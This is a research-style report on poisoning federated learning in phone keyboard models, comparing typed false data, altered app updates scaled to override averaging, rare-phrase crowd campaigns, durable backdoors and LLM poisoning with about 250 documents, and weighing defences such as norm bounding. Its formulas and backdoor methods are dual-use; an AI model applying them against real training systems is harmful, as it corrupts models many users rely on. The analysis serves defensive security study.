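Unskilled participants are limited to data poisoning, in which they supply false data and the genuine app trains on it and sends the resulting update. An expert who controls the app's software can use model poisoning and send any update. Motive does not determine which method a person uses. Weckert targeted a single Berlin street, making it appear red on Google Maps, but he used ordinary phones and the ordinary app. The SETI@home cheats altered files and programs just to climb a ranking.

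An attacker's aim matters even when the skill required is the same. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues poisoned a spam filter called SpamBayes in two ways, both by sending emails. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it turns up in spam. For an untargeted attack, they sent spam that contained a whole English dictionary, which made ordinary words look suspicious. About 100 such emails among 10,000 were enough to make the filter useless to most people. For a targeted attack, they filled the spam with words they expected to find in one particular message, such as a rival company's bid for a contract. When they guessed the words well, the filter kept that message out of the inbox 90 per cent of the time.

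### Poisoning with an ordinary phone

A phone's owner can poison a keyboard model's training data just by typing false text. The keyboard stores some of that text as training examples, as it does with everyone's. If the server later picks the phone, the genuine app computes an update from those examples as usual, and the phone passes attestation.

In a prank, the phone's owner doesn't alter the update directly, which limits the harm. A next-word model gives every word in its vocabulary a score, then turns the scores into probabilities. In the usual training method, each example pushes up the score of the word the user typed, in proportion to one minus the probability the model had given that word. If the probability was 10 per cent, the push is 0.9, and if it was 90 per cent, the push is 0.1. The push for each word can't exceed 1, however absurd the sentence, and repeating a sentence has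 less and less effect as the phone's copy of the model learns it.

Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate the same limit with a function that returns the larger of two numbers. Training depends on the function's gradient, which is how fast the output changes when one input changes, and this is always 0 or 1. False data can therefore only produce a 0 or a 1 at that point in the calculation, while someone who writes the update directly can insert a much larger number, such as a million.

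A prankster who types more false text produces a larger update, which can change the model more. On Gboard the extra effect is small, because every phone has equal weight and the app scales down large updates.

Data poisoners also can't see the model they are trying to corrupt. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, the model that makes suggestions on a phone is separate from the one in training, so a prankster learns nothing about the model in training by experimenting with the suggestions.

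### Why nonsense cancels and a shared phrase adds up

Suppose that 800 people out of 800,000 want to spoil a keyboard model. This is 0.1 per cent, the ceiling that Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed for data poisoning. They all type the same opening words and follow them with a false ending. For simplicity, assume that each person counts once and that the finished model reproduces the proportions in its data. Half of the honest people who type the opening words choose the same ending, which is the one the keyboard should suggest.

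| Opening words | What the 800 people type next | Share of the best honest ending | Share of each false ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common (400,000 honest people type them) | 800 different endings | 49.9% | 0.0002% |
| Common | The same ending | 49.9% | 0.2% |
| Rare (160 honest people type them) | 800 different endings | 8.3% | 0.1% |
| Rare | The same ending | 8.3% | 83% |

The keyboard suggests the false ending only if the opening words are rare and the 800 people agree on what to type. If they each type something different after the rare words, the keyboard still suggests the honest people's most common ending, even though the 800 outnumber them five to one. It shows only the likeliest words, and no single false ending is nearly as common as that one.

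Updates that point in unrelated directions also largely cancel when added together. The sum of 800 such updates of equal size is only about 28 times as large as one of them (the square root of 800), compared with 800 times if they all point the same way. Updates from real nonsense text don't cancel completely, because they all slightly lower the probability the model assigns to the words honest users type.

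Researchers who study coordinated users call this algorithmic collective action, and their theory explains why rarity matters so much. *Crowding Out the Noise* (Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, 2025) considers a group that supplies a share α of the training data and wants to steer the model to a chosen state. The group must first cancel the effect of everyone else's data, which requires its own data to pull in the opposite direction (1 − α)/α times as hard. A group with 10 per cent of the data must pull nine times as hard as the honest users, and one with 0.1 per cent must pull 999 times as hard. Since each real example has a limited pull, a small group cannot succeed where the honest pull is strong. It has a good chance where the honest pull is close to zero, as it is for words that hardly anybody types.

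In simulations of ordinary centralised training, Solanki and colleagues found that differential privacy made such a group less effective, because it limits each example's influence and adds noise. Gboard limits each phone's whole update instead, but the effect should be similar. The 83 per cent in the table is therefore too high for a real keyboard, where the noise may keep the model from learning a phrase that fewer than a thousand people type.

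*Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) uses a realistic music recommendation model to test how hypothetical fans could get a streaming service to recommend a little-known artist. The fans all add the same song to their playlists, and one of their strategies exploits rarely played songs, which appear in few other training examples. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports that fans who controlled less than 0.01 per cent of the training data could get the song recommended up to 40 times as often. Altering a single playlist had very little effect. The fans needed hardly any technical skill, and most other recommendations stayed the same, so the service would have had little reason to notice.

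Such fans are not obviously malicious, and Baumann and Mendler-Dünner do not regard them as attackers. The operator of a keyboard app would have the same difficulty judging a phrase that thousands of people suddenly began to type. It might be a campaign or a new catchphrase that the model ought to learn.

Agreement is harder to maintain across several groups. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed groups that act on the same model and found that the result depends on their size and how well their goals align. Two campaigns that teach a keyboard different endings for the same words would compete with each other as well as with honest users.

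Backdoors that use rare inputs also work in federated learning. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) planted them by changing only the data on malicious clients, using inputs that the other clients almost never had. In one test, they labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. In another, with 80,000 simulated Reddit users, they completed sentences about Athens with insulting words. Across their tests, including some in which the attacker also controlled the software, the attack worked when 0.5 to 1 per cent of clients were malicious. It weakened when honest clients also held the unusual examples with correct labels, but still worked fairly well when honest clients held half of those examples.

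Wang and colleagues had to choose the mixture of false and genuine data with some care, because too much or too little false data spoiled the attack. Pranksters would not tune the mixture, but their phones would contain one anyway, since people also use them to write ordinary messages. A bigger obstacle is the number of pranksters needed, since even 0.5 per cent of users is five times the maximum that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic for data poisoning.

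A rare phrase is also a poor target, because few people will see the result. In the example above, the campaign takes over a suggestion for only 160 honest people. The exception is a phrase that is rare during training but common afterwards, such as the name of an unreleased product. Kaspersky's engineers exploited a similar gap in their spam filter when they forged emails dated a year ahead.

### Poisoning with a modified app

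An attacker who controls the app's software can directly choose the update it sends. A plain average divides every update by n, the number of phones in the round, so the attacker can cancel the division by multiplying their update by n.

Let w be the model's parameters before the round and X the parameters that the attacker wants. If all phones have equal weight, the attacker sends n(X − w), and the server computes

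w(new) = w + [n(X − w) + the sum of the honest updates] / n

= X + (the sum of the honest updates) / n

Late in training, the honest updates are small and mostly cancel each other out, so an attacker who scales up their own update enough can make the new model almost exactly the one they want. Suppose a parameter is at 0.50, the attacker wants it at 0.90, and the round has 100 phones. The server averages the updates, so an ordinary update of +0.40 would move the parameter by only 0.004, while an update of +40 would move it the full 0.40. In a Gboard round of 6,500 phones, the attacker would have to send +2,600.

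This is the same trick as the app-store rating of −14,300 described earlier, and norm bounding stops it. But if the server takes a plain average and uses secure aggregation, it adds the +2,600 into the total before anyone can see it.

An expert who wants general damage can use almost any bad model as X. The strongest method that Shejwalkar and colleagues devised adjusts the parameters to increase the model's errors on genuine data, then shrinks the update until it fits within the server's limit. A backdoor takes more care because the attacker must train a model that makes the chosen error but otherwise performs as well as before, which requires both genuine and false examples.

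Google's new system for Gboard should close this route for keyboard models, because Google's program now computes the updates inside sealed hardware. Someone who controlled a phone's software could still invent training examples, and faster than by typing, but could not multiply the resulting update.

### The 2018 backdoor experiment

The scaling trick became widely known through Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who tried it on a word predictor and an image classifier in 2018.

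The word-predictor experiment treated 83,293 Reddit users as separate participants, with an average of 247 posts each. Every round used 100 of them, chosen at random. The model had 10 million parameters, somewhat more than Gboard's. The attacker wanted it to finish certain sentences with a chosen word, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is" or "Bing" after "search online using". Someone could use such a backdoor for advertising or politics, and it would work on anyone who typed the opening words.

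The image classifier was trained on 50,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles, divided among 100 participants, ten of whom took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to classify certain cars as birds. The three versions of the backdoor targeted green cars, cars with racing stripes and cars in front of a striped wall. Only the attacker had training images with these features. The researchers held out three images of each kind and tested the backdoor on 1,000 rotated and cropped copies of them.

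In both tests, the attacker multiplied its update by 100. The image test had only ten participants per round, but its server applied a tenth of the average update, so the attacker had to offset both the averaging and this reduction.

One malicious participant in a single round immediately raised the model's accuracy on the backdoor, meaning how often it gave the attacker's answer, to almost 100 per cent without reducing its accuracy on everything else. In a separate test, the attacker planted ten sentences at once. The model learned all of them with at least 90 per cent accuracy and lost less than one percentage point on ordinary text. When the attacker poisoned only the data and did not alter the update, a single round had no effect.

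The researchers then varied the number of malicious participants and averaged the backdoor's accuracy over 100 rounds. With model poisoning, 0.01 per cent of the Reddit users, or about eight people, achieved an average of 50 per cent. Eight people out of 83,293 would together be picked only about once in 100 rounds, so this result depended on a single update having a lasting effect. Data poisoning needed 2.5 per cent of users, or two or three in every round, for a similar result. In the image test, 1 per cent of participants did as well with model poisoning as 20 per cent did with data poisoning.

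Bagdasaryan and colleagues are inconsistent about the size of the gap. They state in their introduction that data poisoning took 400 malicious participants, but 2.5 per cent of the Reddit users is about 2,080. Model poisoning therefore needed either 50 or roughly 250 times fewer people, which is a large advantage in both cases.

The backdoors faded as honest participants went on training the model. They faded faster when there was more honest data on the subject, which is also what decides whether a crowd can succeed. A backdoor on the common words "like driving" was one of the weakest, and it still worked for more than 20 rounds. Backdoors on unusual sentences lasted longer because most of the word predictor's parameters belong to individual words, so honest users seldom overwrite an attacker's changes to a rare word. The backdoor for green cars faded sooner than the one for striped walls,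 perhaps because green cars look more like the cars in other people's photographs.

Backdoors planted in the first rounds disappeared quickly because the model was still changing a lot. Those planted after about round 1,000 of 10,000 tended to last a long time.

The Japanese Gboard model described earlier went through about 79 rounds a day. At that rate, a backdoor that lasted 20 rounds would be gone in about six hours. It would reach users only if the attacker's phone happened to be picked just before training ended, so an attacker who cannot choose when the phone is picked needs a backdoor that lasts longer.

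### What later research changed

The 2018 experiment favoured the attacker because the server accepted updates of any size in the main tests, and nobody else had pictures that contradicted the backdoor in the image test. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues changed both conditions in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019). They used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 people per round, and the attacker tried to make the model classify certain people's sevens as ones. Honest participants could hold correctly labelled examples of those sevens.

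The attack was much weaker when fewer than 1 per cent of participants were malicious. On average, an attacker appeared in every round at 3.3 per cent but only every ten rounds at 0.33 per cent, which gave honest participants time to undo the damage. The attack also became harder as the attacker tried to make the model misread more people's handwriting. Norm bounding largely stopped the attack without making the model noticeably worse.

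Wang and colleagues published their work on rare inputs partly in reply to Sun and colleagues. The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because Wang and colleagues looked for errors that training on honest users' data would not correct, whereas Sun and colleagues chose one that it could. Norm bounding also seems to protect some models better than others. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), norm bounding cut a backdoor's accuracy from 90 to 26 per cent on images, but only to between 60 and 70 per cent on Reddit word prediction.

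Attackers' methods have since improved most in how long a backdoor lasts. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2023), researchers began to treat durability as a formal goal only in 2021. *SPA* (2025) describes a backdoor that builds on features the model already uses for its normal task, so honest training is less likely to remove it. In the experiment, three malicious clients attacked for 100 rounds and then stopped. The backdoor stayed above 90 per cent accuracy for the remaining 900 or so rounds, while the backdoors from all but one of the older methods tested faded quickly. At the Japanese model's speed, 900 rounds would take more than 11 days.

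*STAIN-FL* (2026) compares constant attacks with occasional ones. Under federated averaging, constant attacks reached an average peak of 77 per cent accuracy and occasional ones reached 57 per cent. The occasional attacks were stealthier, and averaging in honest updates afterwards did not reliably remove them. An attacker on a phone network can only attack occasionally, so the lower figure is more relevant.

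These newer methods change how the malicious clients train, which a prankster who only types can't do. Such a prankster is still most likely to have a lasting effect by typing a phrase that nobody else uses.

### How the operator might notice

Untargeted attacks slightly affect everyone, while targeted attacks have a large effect on a few people. Sun and colleagues, like NIST, consider untargeted attacks easier to detect. Shejwalkar and colleagues disagree, arguing that if an attack held a model to 80 per cent accuracy, its operator would have no way of knowing it could have reached 85.

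Both can be right, depending on when the attack starts. If it begins halfway through training, the operator sees accuracy drop from one round to the next. If it has been going on from the start, the operator has no unaffected model to compare with, unless an earlier version is already in use. A company training its first model has no earlier version, but Google has one for most of its keyboard models, so a large loss of accuracy would be hard to miss there.

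A good backdoor leaves general accuracy unchanged, so neither comparison would reveal it. Nelson and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to defend their spam filter by measuring how much each training email harmed its accuracy on other emails. The defence caught every dictionary email with no false alarms, but it could not tell the targeted emails from ordinary spam, because the message they were meant to block had not arrived yet.

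| | Lone user typing nonsense | Crowd typing one phrase | Expert degrading the model | Expert planting a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | One ordinary phone | Many ordinary phones | Control of the app on enough phones to be picked | The same, though one round may be enough without norm bounding |
| Knowledge | None | Which phrases are rare | The current model, which a phone receives when picked | The current model and suitable examples |
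| Main cost | A little time | Organising people | Phones and engineering | Phones and engineering |
| Persistence | Fades when the user stops | Longest for rare phrases | Can last all through training if the attack continues | From about 20 to 900 rounds in the experiments above |
| What users see | Nothing | A false suggestion after that phrase | Slightly or much worse suggestions everywhere | An error on certain inputs only |
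| How the operator might notice | Probably never | A complaint, or a test of that phrase | A fall in accuracy | A complaint, or a test of the right input |

A crowd of pranksters and an expert planting a backdoor look much alike to the operator, since both leave a model that works except for one wrong answer. But the crowd has to recruit in public, so the operator may well read about its plan online.

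### Does AI lower the skill needed?

Shejwalkar and colleagues argued in 2021 that model poisoners would be few, partly because an attacker might need a team of skilled engineers. Reports from October 2026 cast doubt on the need for a team.

Two articles describe decompilation, the reconstruction of readable, editable source code from a finished program. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reports on the closure of decomp.dev, a website where hobbyists worked together to decompile video games. A game of moderate size used to take several contributors years. The site's administrator, known as Encounter, wrote that "anyone with an AI subscription" could now produce a basic working version, although many of the results were half-finished. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* describes a developer who used 17 AI agents to rebuild a playable Call of Duty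 game from 2009.

Neither article mentions federated learning, so their relevance to it is an inference. To alter a federated client, an attacker must first understand a finished app, possibly without its source code. AI has made this kind of work easier, and one capable hobbyist can probably now do much of what would have taken a team in 2021.

TechSpot gives three reasons for the hobbyists' success, and they apply only partly to phones. Volunteers had already spent five or six years on many of the games, and good tools were available. Most importantly, an AI agent could check whether its rebuilt code produced exactly the same program as the original, and keep trying until it did.

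Someone attacking federated learning on phones gets much less feedback than a hobbyist working on an old game. The server does not report what an update did to the model, and each phone gets only a few chances to try. The attacker can practise on a simulation at home, using code that Sun and colleagues published in 2019, but a simulation cannot show whether the real server will accept the update. The app and its training tasks also keep changing, whereas an old game stays the same.

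Someone who understands the app still needs a way to get a modified copy past attestation, and the articles contain no evidence that AI makes this easier. AI also doesn't make phones cheaper, and it doesn't increase a single phone's influence on the model when the operator uses norm bounding and equal weights.

Cheaper labour therefore reduces the cost of an attack proportionally more when the target is small. An attacker would need $2.5 million worth of phones to control 0.01 per cent of all Gboard devices, so saving the wages of a few engineers would make little difference. The phones needed to attack the smallest language population would cost only $2,000. Labour was always the main expense there, so making it cheaper removes most of the barrier.

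The argument that skilled attackers would find more profitable crimes does not apply to hobbyists, who don't need a profit. Encounter complained that some newcomers to decompilation "just want to burn tokens to make number go up" (AI companies measure use in tokens). People who will spend money on AI for that reason might also try to plant a joke in a keyboard.

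## How much damage do realistic numbers of malicious devices do?

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar et al., 2021) is still the most thorough test at realistic shares of malicious devices. When 0.1 per cent of clients supplied false data, or 0.01 per cent sent altered updates, models trained by plain averaging lost between 0.1 and 10 percentage points of accuracy. With a more protective aggregation rule, they lost at most one point. Later papers report heavier damage, but generally with at least 100 times as many attackers.

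### The 2021 experiments

Companies keep the data behind their federated models to themselves, so Shejwalkar and colleagues divided three public datasets among simulated clients.

| Dataset | Task | Clients | Chosen per round | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | Recognise handwritten letters and digits | 34,000 | 50 | 500 |
| CIFAR10 | Sort small photographs into ten classes | 1,000 | 25 | 1,000 |
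| Purchase | Sort shopping records into 100 classes | 5,000 | 25 | 500 |

The FEMNIST images came from only 3,400 writers. Shejwalkar and colleagues split each writer's images into ten uneven parts, which gave them 34,000 clients with about 20 images each. Each CIFAR10 client had about 50 photographs.

The tests covered only untargeted attacks. The data poisoners put false labels on genuine examples. In one version, they swapped the labels by a fixed rule. In the other, they first trained a stand-in for the shared model, then gave each example the label that the stand-in rated least likely. An ordinary prankster would not go to the trouble of training a stand-in, and this method worked less well when the stand-in had a different design from the real model.

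The model poisoners sent updates designed to worsen the model. When the server simply averaged the updates, they multiplied theirs by a huge number, such as 10^20. When the server limited the size of updates, Shejwalkar and colleagues assumed that the attackers knew the limit.

Against a plain average, the attacks cost the following numbers of percentage points:

| Attack | FEMNIST | CIFAR10 | Purchase |
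|---|---|---|---|
| False data from 0.1% of clients | 2 or about 5 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Altered updates from 0.01% of clients | 10 or about 2 | 3.7 | 9 |

FEMNIST has two figures for each attack because the paper's introduction and results section differ. The introduction says false data lowered accuracy by 2 points and altered updates lowered it by 10, while the results section gives about 5 for false data and about 2 for altered updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues left both sets in the version they published in 2022. Shejwalkar's 2023 doctoral dissertation, *Quantifying and Enhancing the Security of Federated Learning*, repeats the results section and drops the introduction's figures. That is some reason to prefer the results section, but the dissertation may simply have reused that section's text.

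Three robust aggregation rules did much better: norm bounding, which shrinks suspiciously large updates; Multi-krum, which discards whole updates that lie far from the rest; and the trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values of each parameter. At realistic shares of malicious devices, no attack lowered accuracy by more than one point on any dataset under any of the three rules.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also tested whether the damage from slow poisoning accumulates. They ran the strongest model poisoning attack against each aggregation rule for 5,000 rounds with 0.1 per cent of clients malicious, ten times the maximum they consider realistic for this kind of attack. Multi-krum and the trimmed mean lost no accuracy, and norm bounding lost less than five percentage points.

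### Why the losses were small

The main reason is that most rounds contained no malicious client. The table below applies the formula for random selection to the FEMNIST test, which used 50 clients per round.

| Compromised share | Rounds with a malicious client | Average wait for the first one | Effect on a plain average | Effect on the robust rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 200 rounds | 2 or 10 points from altered updates | At most 1 point |
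| 0.1% | 4.9% | 20 rounds | 2 or 5 points from false data | At most 1 point from false data |
| 1% | 39.5% | 2 or 3 rounds | Altered updates stop the learning early | Under 1 point in most tests |
| 10% | 99.5% | 1 round | Altered updates stop the learning almost at once | The rules no longer protect the model well |

When 10 per cent of clients were malicious, the more elaborate rules had no clear advantage over norm bounding. On FEMNIST, the trimmed mean lost more accuracy than norm bounding, although in theory it should withstand up to 25 per cent of clients being malicious.

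The reported losses from altered updates, only 2 or 10 points, are smaller than expected, because a single update of unlimited size stops a plain average from learning anything further. With 0.01 per cent of clients malicious, the FEMNIST server would have picked a malicious client two or three times in 500 rounds, on average, and would have picked none in only about 8 per cent of runs. An attacker should therefore have wrecked the model in most runs.

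The way Shejwalkar and colleagues measured damage probably explains this. They compared the highest accuracy the model reached at any time during training, with and without the attack. A model that climbed to 80 per cent and then collapsed in round 300 would still score 80. The result therefore depends heavily on when the server first happens to pick a malicious client. Two runs of the same experiment could easily differ by several points, which may be why the paper reports losses of both 2 and 10.

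This way of measuring is reasonable if the operator saves a copy of the model after every round and can go back to the best one. But it does not support the paper's broader conclusion that plain averaging is highly robust in production. The average wait of 200 rounds depends on choosing only 50 clients per round. With the same share of malicious phones, almost half of Gboard's much larger rounds would include at least one, and the engineers would have to discard all those rounds.

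Norm bounding changes this because it limits the size of every update. Malicious phones appear far more often in Gboard's rounds than in the FEMNIST test but have far less weight each time, and these two effects cancel out over training. This fits the earlier finding that the number of clients per round made no noticeable difference under the robust rules, although Shejwalkar and colleagues only varied it between 10 and 70.

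### Limiting each client's data

In the main test of plain averaging, each data poisoner on FEMNIST trained on 20,000 false examples, about 1,000 times as many as an honest client had. On CIFAR10, each poisoner trained on 50,000 false examples, as many as all the honest clients had combined. The attackers pooled the data from all their devices and made extra examples by adding random noise.

More examples make an attack stronger because the client takes more training steps before it sends its update. FEMNIST clients trained on their data five times in batches of ten. An honest client with 20 images therefore took ten steps, while an attacker with 20,000 took 10,000 steps, so its model could move much further from the shared one.

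A phone could not do that much work in the short time a round allows. Shejwalkar and colleagues think an attacker could use at most 100 times as much data as the average honest client. They varied the amount from one to 10,000 times the average and found that the damage grew only slightly. With up to 1 per cent of clients malicious, they call the damage negligible even at 1,000 times the average, including when the server combines updates by plain averaging. That is hard to reconcile with the 5-point loss on FEMNIST, which came from the same amount of false data and a tenth as many attackers. The introduction's figure of 2 points fits better.

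They recommend that operators limit how many examples each client may use. This works particularly well against pranksters because they run the genuine app, which can stop after a fixed number of examples however much nonsense the owner has typed. Someone who has modified the app can ignore the limit.

Attacks also did less damage when honest clients had more data. With 50 photographs per CIFAR10 client or 200 characters per FEMNIST client, the robust rules stopped nearly all the damage when 1 per cent of clients were malicious. Under the same conditions, plain averaging also withstood false data, but it did not withstand altered updates.

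### Institutions instead of phones

Shejwalkar and colleagues also simulated cross-silo training between organisations. The malicious participants were individual customers or patients who gave their organisation false data, up to 100 times as much as an honest person. The simulations either spread them evenly over 50 organisations or concentrated them in a few.

Neither version did noticeable damage, even with plain averaging. The false data made up too little of any organisation's total to matter when it was spread out. When it was concentrated, it spoiled only a few organisations' updates, and the others outweighed them.

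The researchers did not test what would happen if an organisation itself sent altered updates, because they considered this too unlikely. However, one organisation out of 50 is 2 per cent of the clients and takes part in every round, so it could wreck the model at any time if the server took a plain average of the updates. The safety of cross-silo training therefore depends on the contracts between the organisations as well as on how many of them are malicious.

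### Backdoors need a separate measurement

None of these results shows how well a model would resist a backdoor, because a backdoor leaves general accuracy almost unchanged. Shejwalkar's dissertation reports a separate experiment on CIFAR10 with 1,000 clients and plain averaging, in which the attackers did not scale up their updates. With 2 per cent of clients malicious, a backdoor triggered by a natural feature of the picture worked 83 per cent of the time on average, while the model still classified 84 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly. A version of the Southwest Airlines backdoor described earlier worked 77 per cent of the time. With 10 per cent of clients malicious, both backdoors worked at least 94 per cent of the time.

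Two per cent is 20 times the realistic maximum for data poisoning, so this result does not show that a realistic number of pranksters could plant a backdoor. The strongest evidence that a realistic share of malicious devices could plant one is still the 2018 experiment described earlier, in which eight Reddit users out of 83,293 were enough. However, the server in that experiment accepted updates of any size.

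### Later attacks and how many clients they assume

Three later papers report attacks that seem to contradict the 2021 results, but none achieves its main result with a realistic share of malicious devices.

| Paper | Malicious share | Multiple of the 2021 ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| *BadSampler* (2024) | Up to 10% | 100 for data poisoning, 1,000 if it counts as altered software |
| *Temporal Analysis* (2025) | 25% | 250 for false labels, 2,500 for altered updates |
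| *XFED* (2026) | 1 to 30% | 100 to 3,000 |

*BadSampler* (Liu, Wang and Yuan, 2024) describes an attack that uses no false data. The attacker changes only which of its genuine examples a client trains on, and in what order. Instead of choosing examples at random, the client repeatedly trains on those the model handles worst. The model gets better at those but loses some of what it had learned about everything else, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. Since every example is genuine and the client appears to be training well, a server that looks for strange updates has little evidence of an attack. Against FLTrust, a robust rule that scores how far to trust each update, the attack lowered accuracy by 8.98 per cent compared with the baselines.

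The attack requires replacing the part of the program that selects examples, which a user cannot do by typing. Liu and colleagues suggest that this could happen while developers are building or maintaining the system. An attacker with this access might reach 10 per cent of clients or more, because an app update would install the change on everyone's phone. Shejwalkar and colleagues exclude such insiders, arguing that they could probably control the server too.

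Mapakshi, Akther and Stamp (2025), in *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning*, studied when an attack does most harm. They trained eight types of model to recognise handwritten digits, with 50 or 100 clients and only ten rounds. The malicious clients attacked throughout, in the middle 30 per cent of rounds, or in the last 30 per cent. False labels did little harm in the middle rounds, because later honest training repaired the damage, but did more in the last rounds. Altered updates did much more harm than false labels, and left three of the neural networks little better than guessing.

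These losses were measured with a quarter of the clients malicious, so their sizes are almost no guide to the damage on phones. The finding about timing is more useful. It fits Cao and Gong's argument that an attack near the end leaves no time for repair, and it shows what the 2021 measure could miss. Shejwalkar and colleagues recorded the best accuracy at any point in training, so an attack in the last few rounds would hardly have affected their results. Mapakshi and colleagues tested the final model, which an operator would release unless it had kept an earlier copy.

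*XFED* (April 2026) is the most serious challenge, because its attack avoids a practical difficulty, the need for a network to control the malicious clients. Most earlier attacks need one because their clients share information and send nearly identical updates. In *XFED*, malware on each phone works alone. It computes an honest update, then pushes it in a harmful direction that the attacker fixed in advance. It uses the shared model's changes in earlier rounds to estimate how far it can push. The attack got past eight defences on six datasets and did more damage than six older attacks.

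The tests used a realistic number of clients for a small cross-device project, but *XFED* accepts the usual estimate that an attacker needs about 20 per cent of clients, which is 200,000 phones out of a million. A round of 100 clients would then include about 20 malicious ones. At the 2021 ceiling, 99 rounds in 100 would include none. Malicious phones are harder to trace if they don't communicate with each other, but the attacker still has to infect them.

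The attack also needs information that real phones rarely get. Each malicious client uses the sequence of models it has received to estimate how large a malicious update to send. In the Japanese Gboard training run, the average participating phone took part a little more than twice, so malware on such a phone would have had only two or three models to compare, sometimes received weeks apart.

### Does the number matter more than the share?

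All these comparisons assume that an attacker's strength depends on the percentage of clients they control. A finding about large language models casts doubt on this. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 malicious documents could plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes, regardless of how much clean text the models were also trained on.

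The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text per parameter, so the amount of text grew in proportion to model size. Each malicious document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The backdoor worked if the finished model produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally otherwise.

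The attack failed with 100 malicious documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they taught an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and when they fine-tuned a chatbot to obey harmful requests.

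If this held for phones, the low percentages in the 2021 paper would not be very reassuring, since a million people could easily include 250 pranksters. Part of the finding probably carries over. Honest text hardly ever contains the trigger, so it doesn't train the model to respond differently. An attack on a rare phrase typed on a keyboard has the same advantage, as the earlier example of 800 people typing one false ending showed. An untargeted attack has to overcome the training from all the honest clients, so the share of malicious clients still matters there.

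But federated averaging differs from ordinary training in how often the model is exposed to poisoned data. Souly and colleagues' models trained on each malicious document once, whatever the size of the dataset, and a larger dataset only made training longer. A federated server normally runs a set number of rounds and picks phones at random, without working through the whole population, so a fixed group of malicious phones gets picked less often as the population grows.

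Suppose that K of the N phones in a population are malicious, and that training lasts T rounds with n phones in each. On average, each phone takes part Tn/N times, and each time it has 1/n of the weight. The combined weight of the malicious phones over the whole of training is

K × (Tn/N) × (1/n) = TK/N

The number of phones per round cancels out, and what remains is the share, K/N, multiplied by the number of rounds. For 250 malicious phones and 3,000 rounds of 6,500, the smallest and largest Gboard populations from 2023 compare as follows:

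| Population | Malicious contributions in total | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 million | About 6,100 | 0.94 of one round |
| 16.6 million | About 290 | 0.045 of one round |

The same 250 people have about a twentieth of the influence in the larger population. For phones, the damage therefore depends on how many malicious contributions the server accepts, relative to the size of a round. That number depends on how many people are malicious, how large the population is, and how long training lasts.

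Another of Souly and colleagues' results may favour pranksters who are spread across training rounds. When many malicious examples were packed into the same training batch, it took more of them in total to poison the model. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model has to take a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data. A round of federated learning changes the shared model in a single step, so ten malicious phones would influence ten steps if they took part in different rounds, but only one if they all took part in the same round. If they are right, spreading a group out over time would not make it less effective.

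Other differences make models trained on phones harder to poison. The smallest model that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch was roughly 100 times the size of Gboard's largest. They note that larger models learn from fewer examples, so a tiny keyboard model might need more than 250 poisoned examples. Gboard also limits each phone's update and adds noise, and the study tested neither defense. When they continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened.

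Google's new system for Gboard may bring phones closer to the language-model case. It trained the Japanese model on every upload it collected, so random selection would not have left out any prankster's upload. A fixed number of malicious uploads would keep its influence if Google added more rounds as the population grew, but would lose some if Google made the rounds larger instead.

Nobody seems to have tested this directly. A good experiment would keep the number of malicious clients fixed while the population grows. Shejwalkar and colleagues varied the number of clients but kept the malicious share at 1 per cent.

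### What simulations leave out

The 2021 experiments came closer to real phone networks than most, but they were still small. CIFAR10 had 1,000 clients, so 0.01 per cent is a tenth of a client. The result at that share can only represent an average rate of attack. FEMNIST had 34,000 clients, but they were made by splitting up the data of 3,400 people. The data was also fixed, so the simulations can't show whether honest training would still repair the damage as real owners change what they type, go on holiday and pick up new slang.

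Some simplifications in simulations help the attackers, because simulated malicious clients know the server's limits, pool their data freely and never fail attestation. Simulations also usually pick malicious clients at random, which helps the operator because a real campaign might be concentrated in one language.

Training on real phones can also last longer than these experiments. Shejwalkar and colleagues' longest test had 5,000 rounds, which would take about two months at the speed of the Japanese Gboard model. If an operator keeps improving the same model for years, or builds each new version on the last, small errors have more time to accumulate, but honest users also have more time to correct them. No experiment of a few thousand rounds can show which effect would be larger.

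Average accuracy hides damage to rare inputs. If one test sentence in 100,000 contains a particular name, a model that always gets that name wrong loses only 0.001 percentage points of accuracy. People with that name would notice the errors, but the drop would be too small to see on a chart of the model's accuracy.

Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that accuracy losses of a few percentage points can be hard to recognise even when they affect everyone. Their own paper shows how easily such a gap can go unnoticed, as it gives the Purchase model's accuracy without any attack as 85.4 per cent in the introduction and 81.2 per cent in the appendix. That difference is larger than the loss most of their attacks caused at realistic shares of malicious devices.

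## Which defences work when the operator cannot inspect the devices?

Norm bounding, which limits the size of each update, gives the most protection for the least effort. It stops one altered phone from overwhelming the average, and it works alongside secure aggregation because the phone can apply it before masking its update. But it does little against the false updates of ordinary size that pranksters send. Some other rules can remove those, but they must compare individual updates, and they often discard updates from honest people whose data is unusual. Operators therefore also need attestation to keep altered apps out, and tests to catch a bad model before its release.

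### Four rules for combining updates

Suppose that a round has n phones and the model has d parameters, so each update is a list of d numbers. Norm bounding limits an update's overall size, or norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers:

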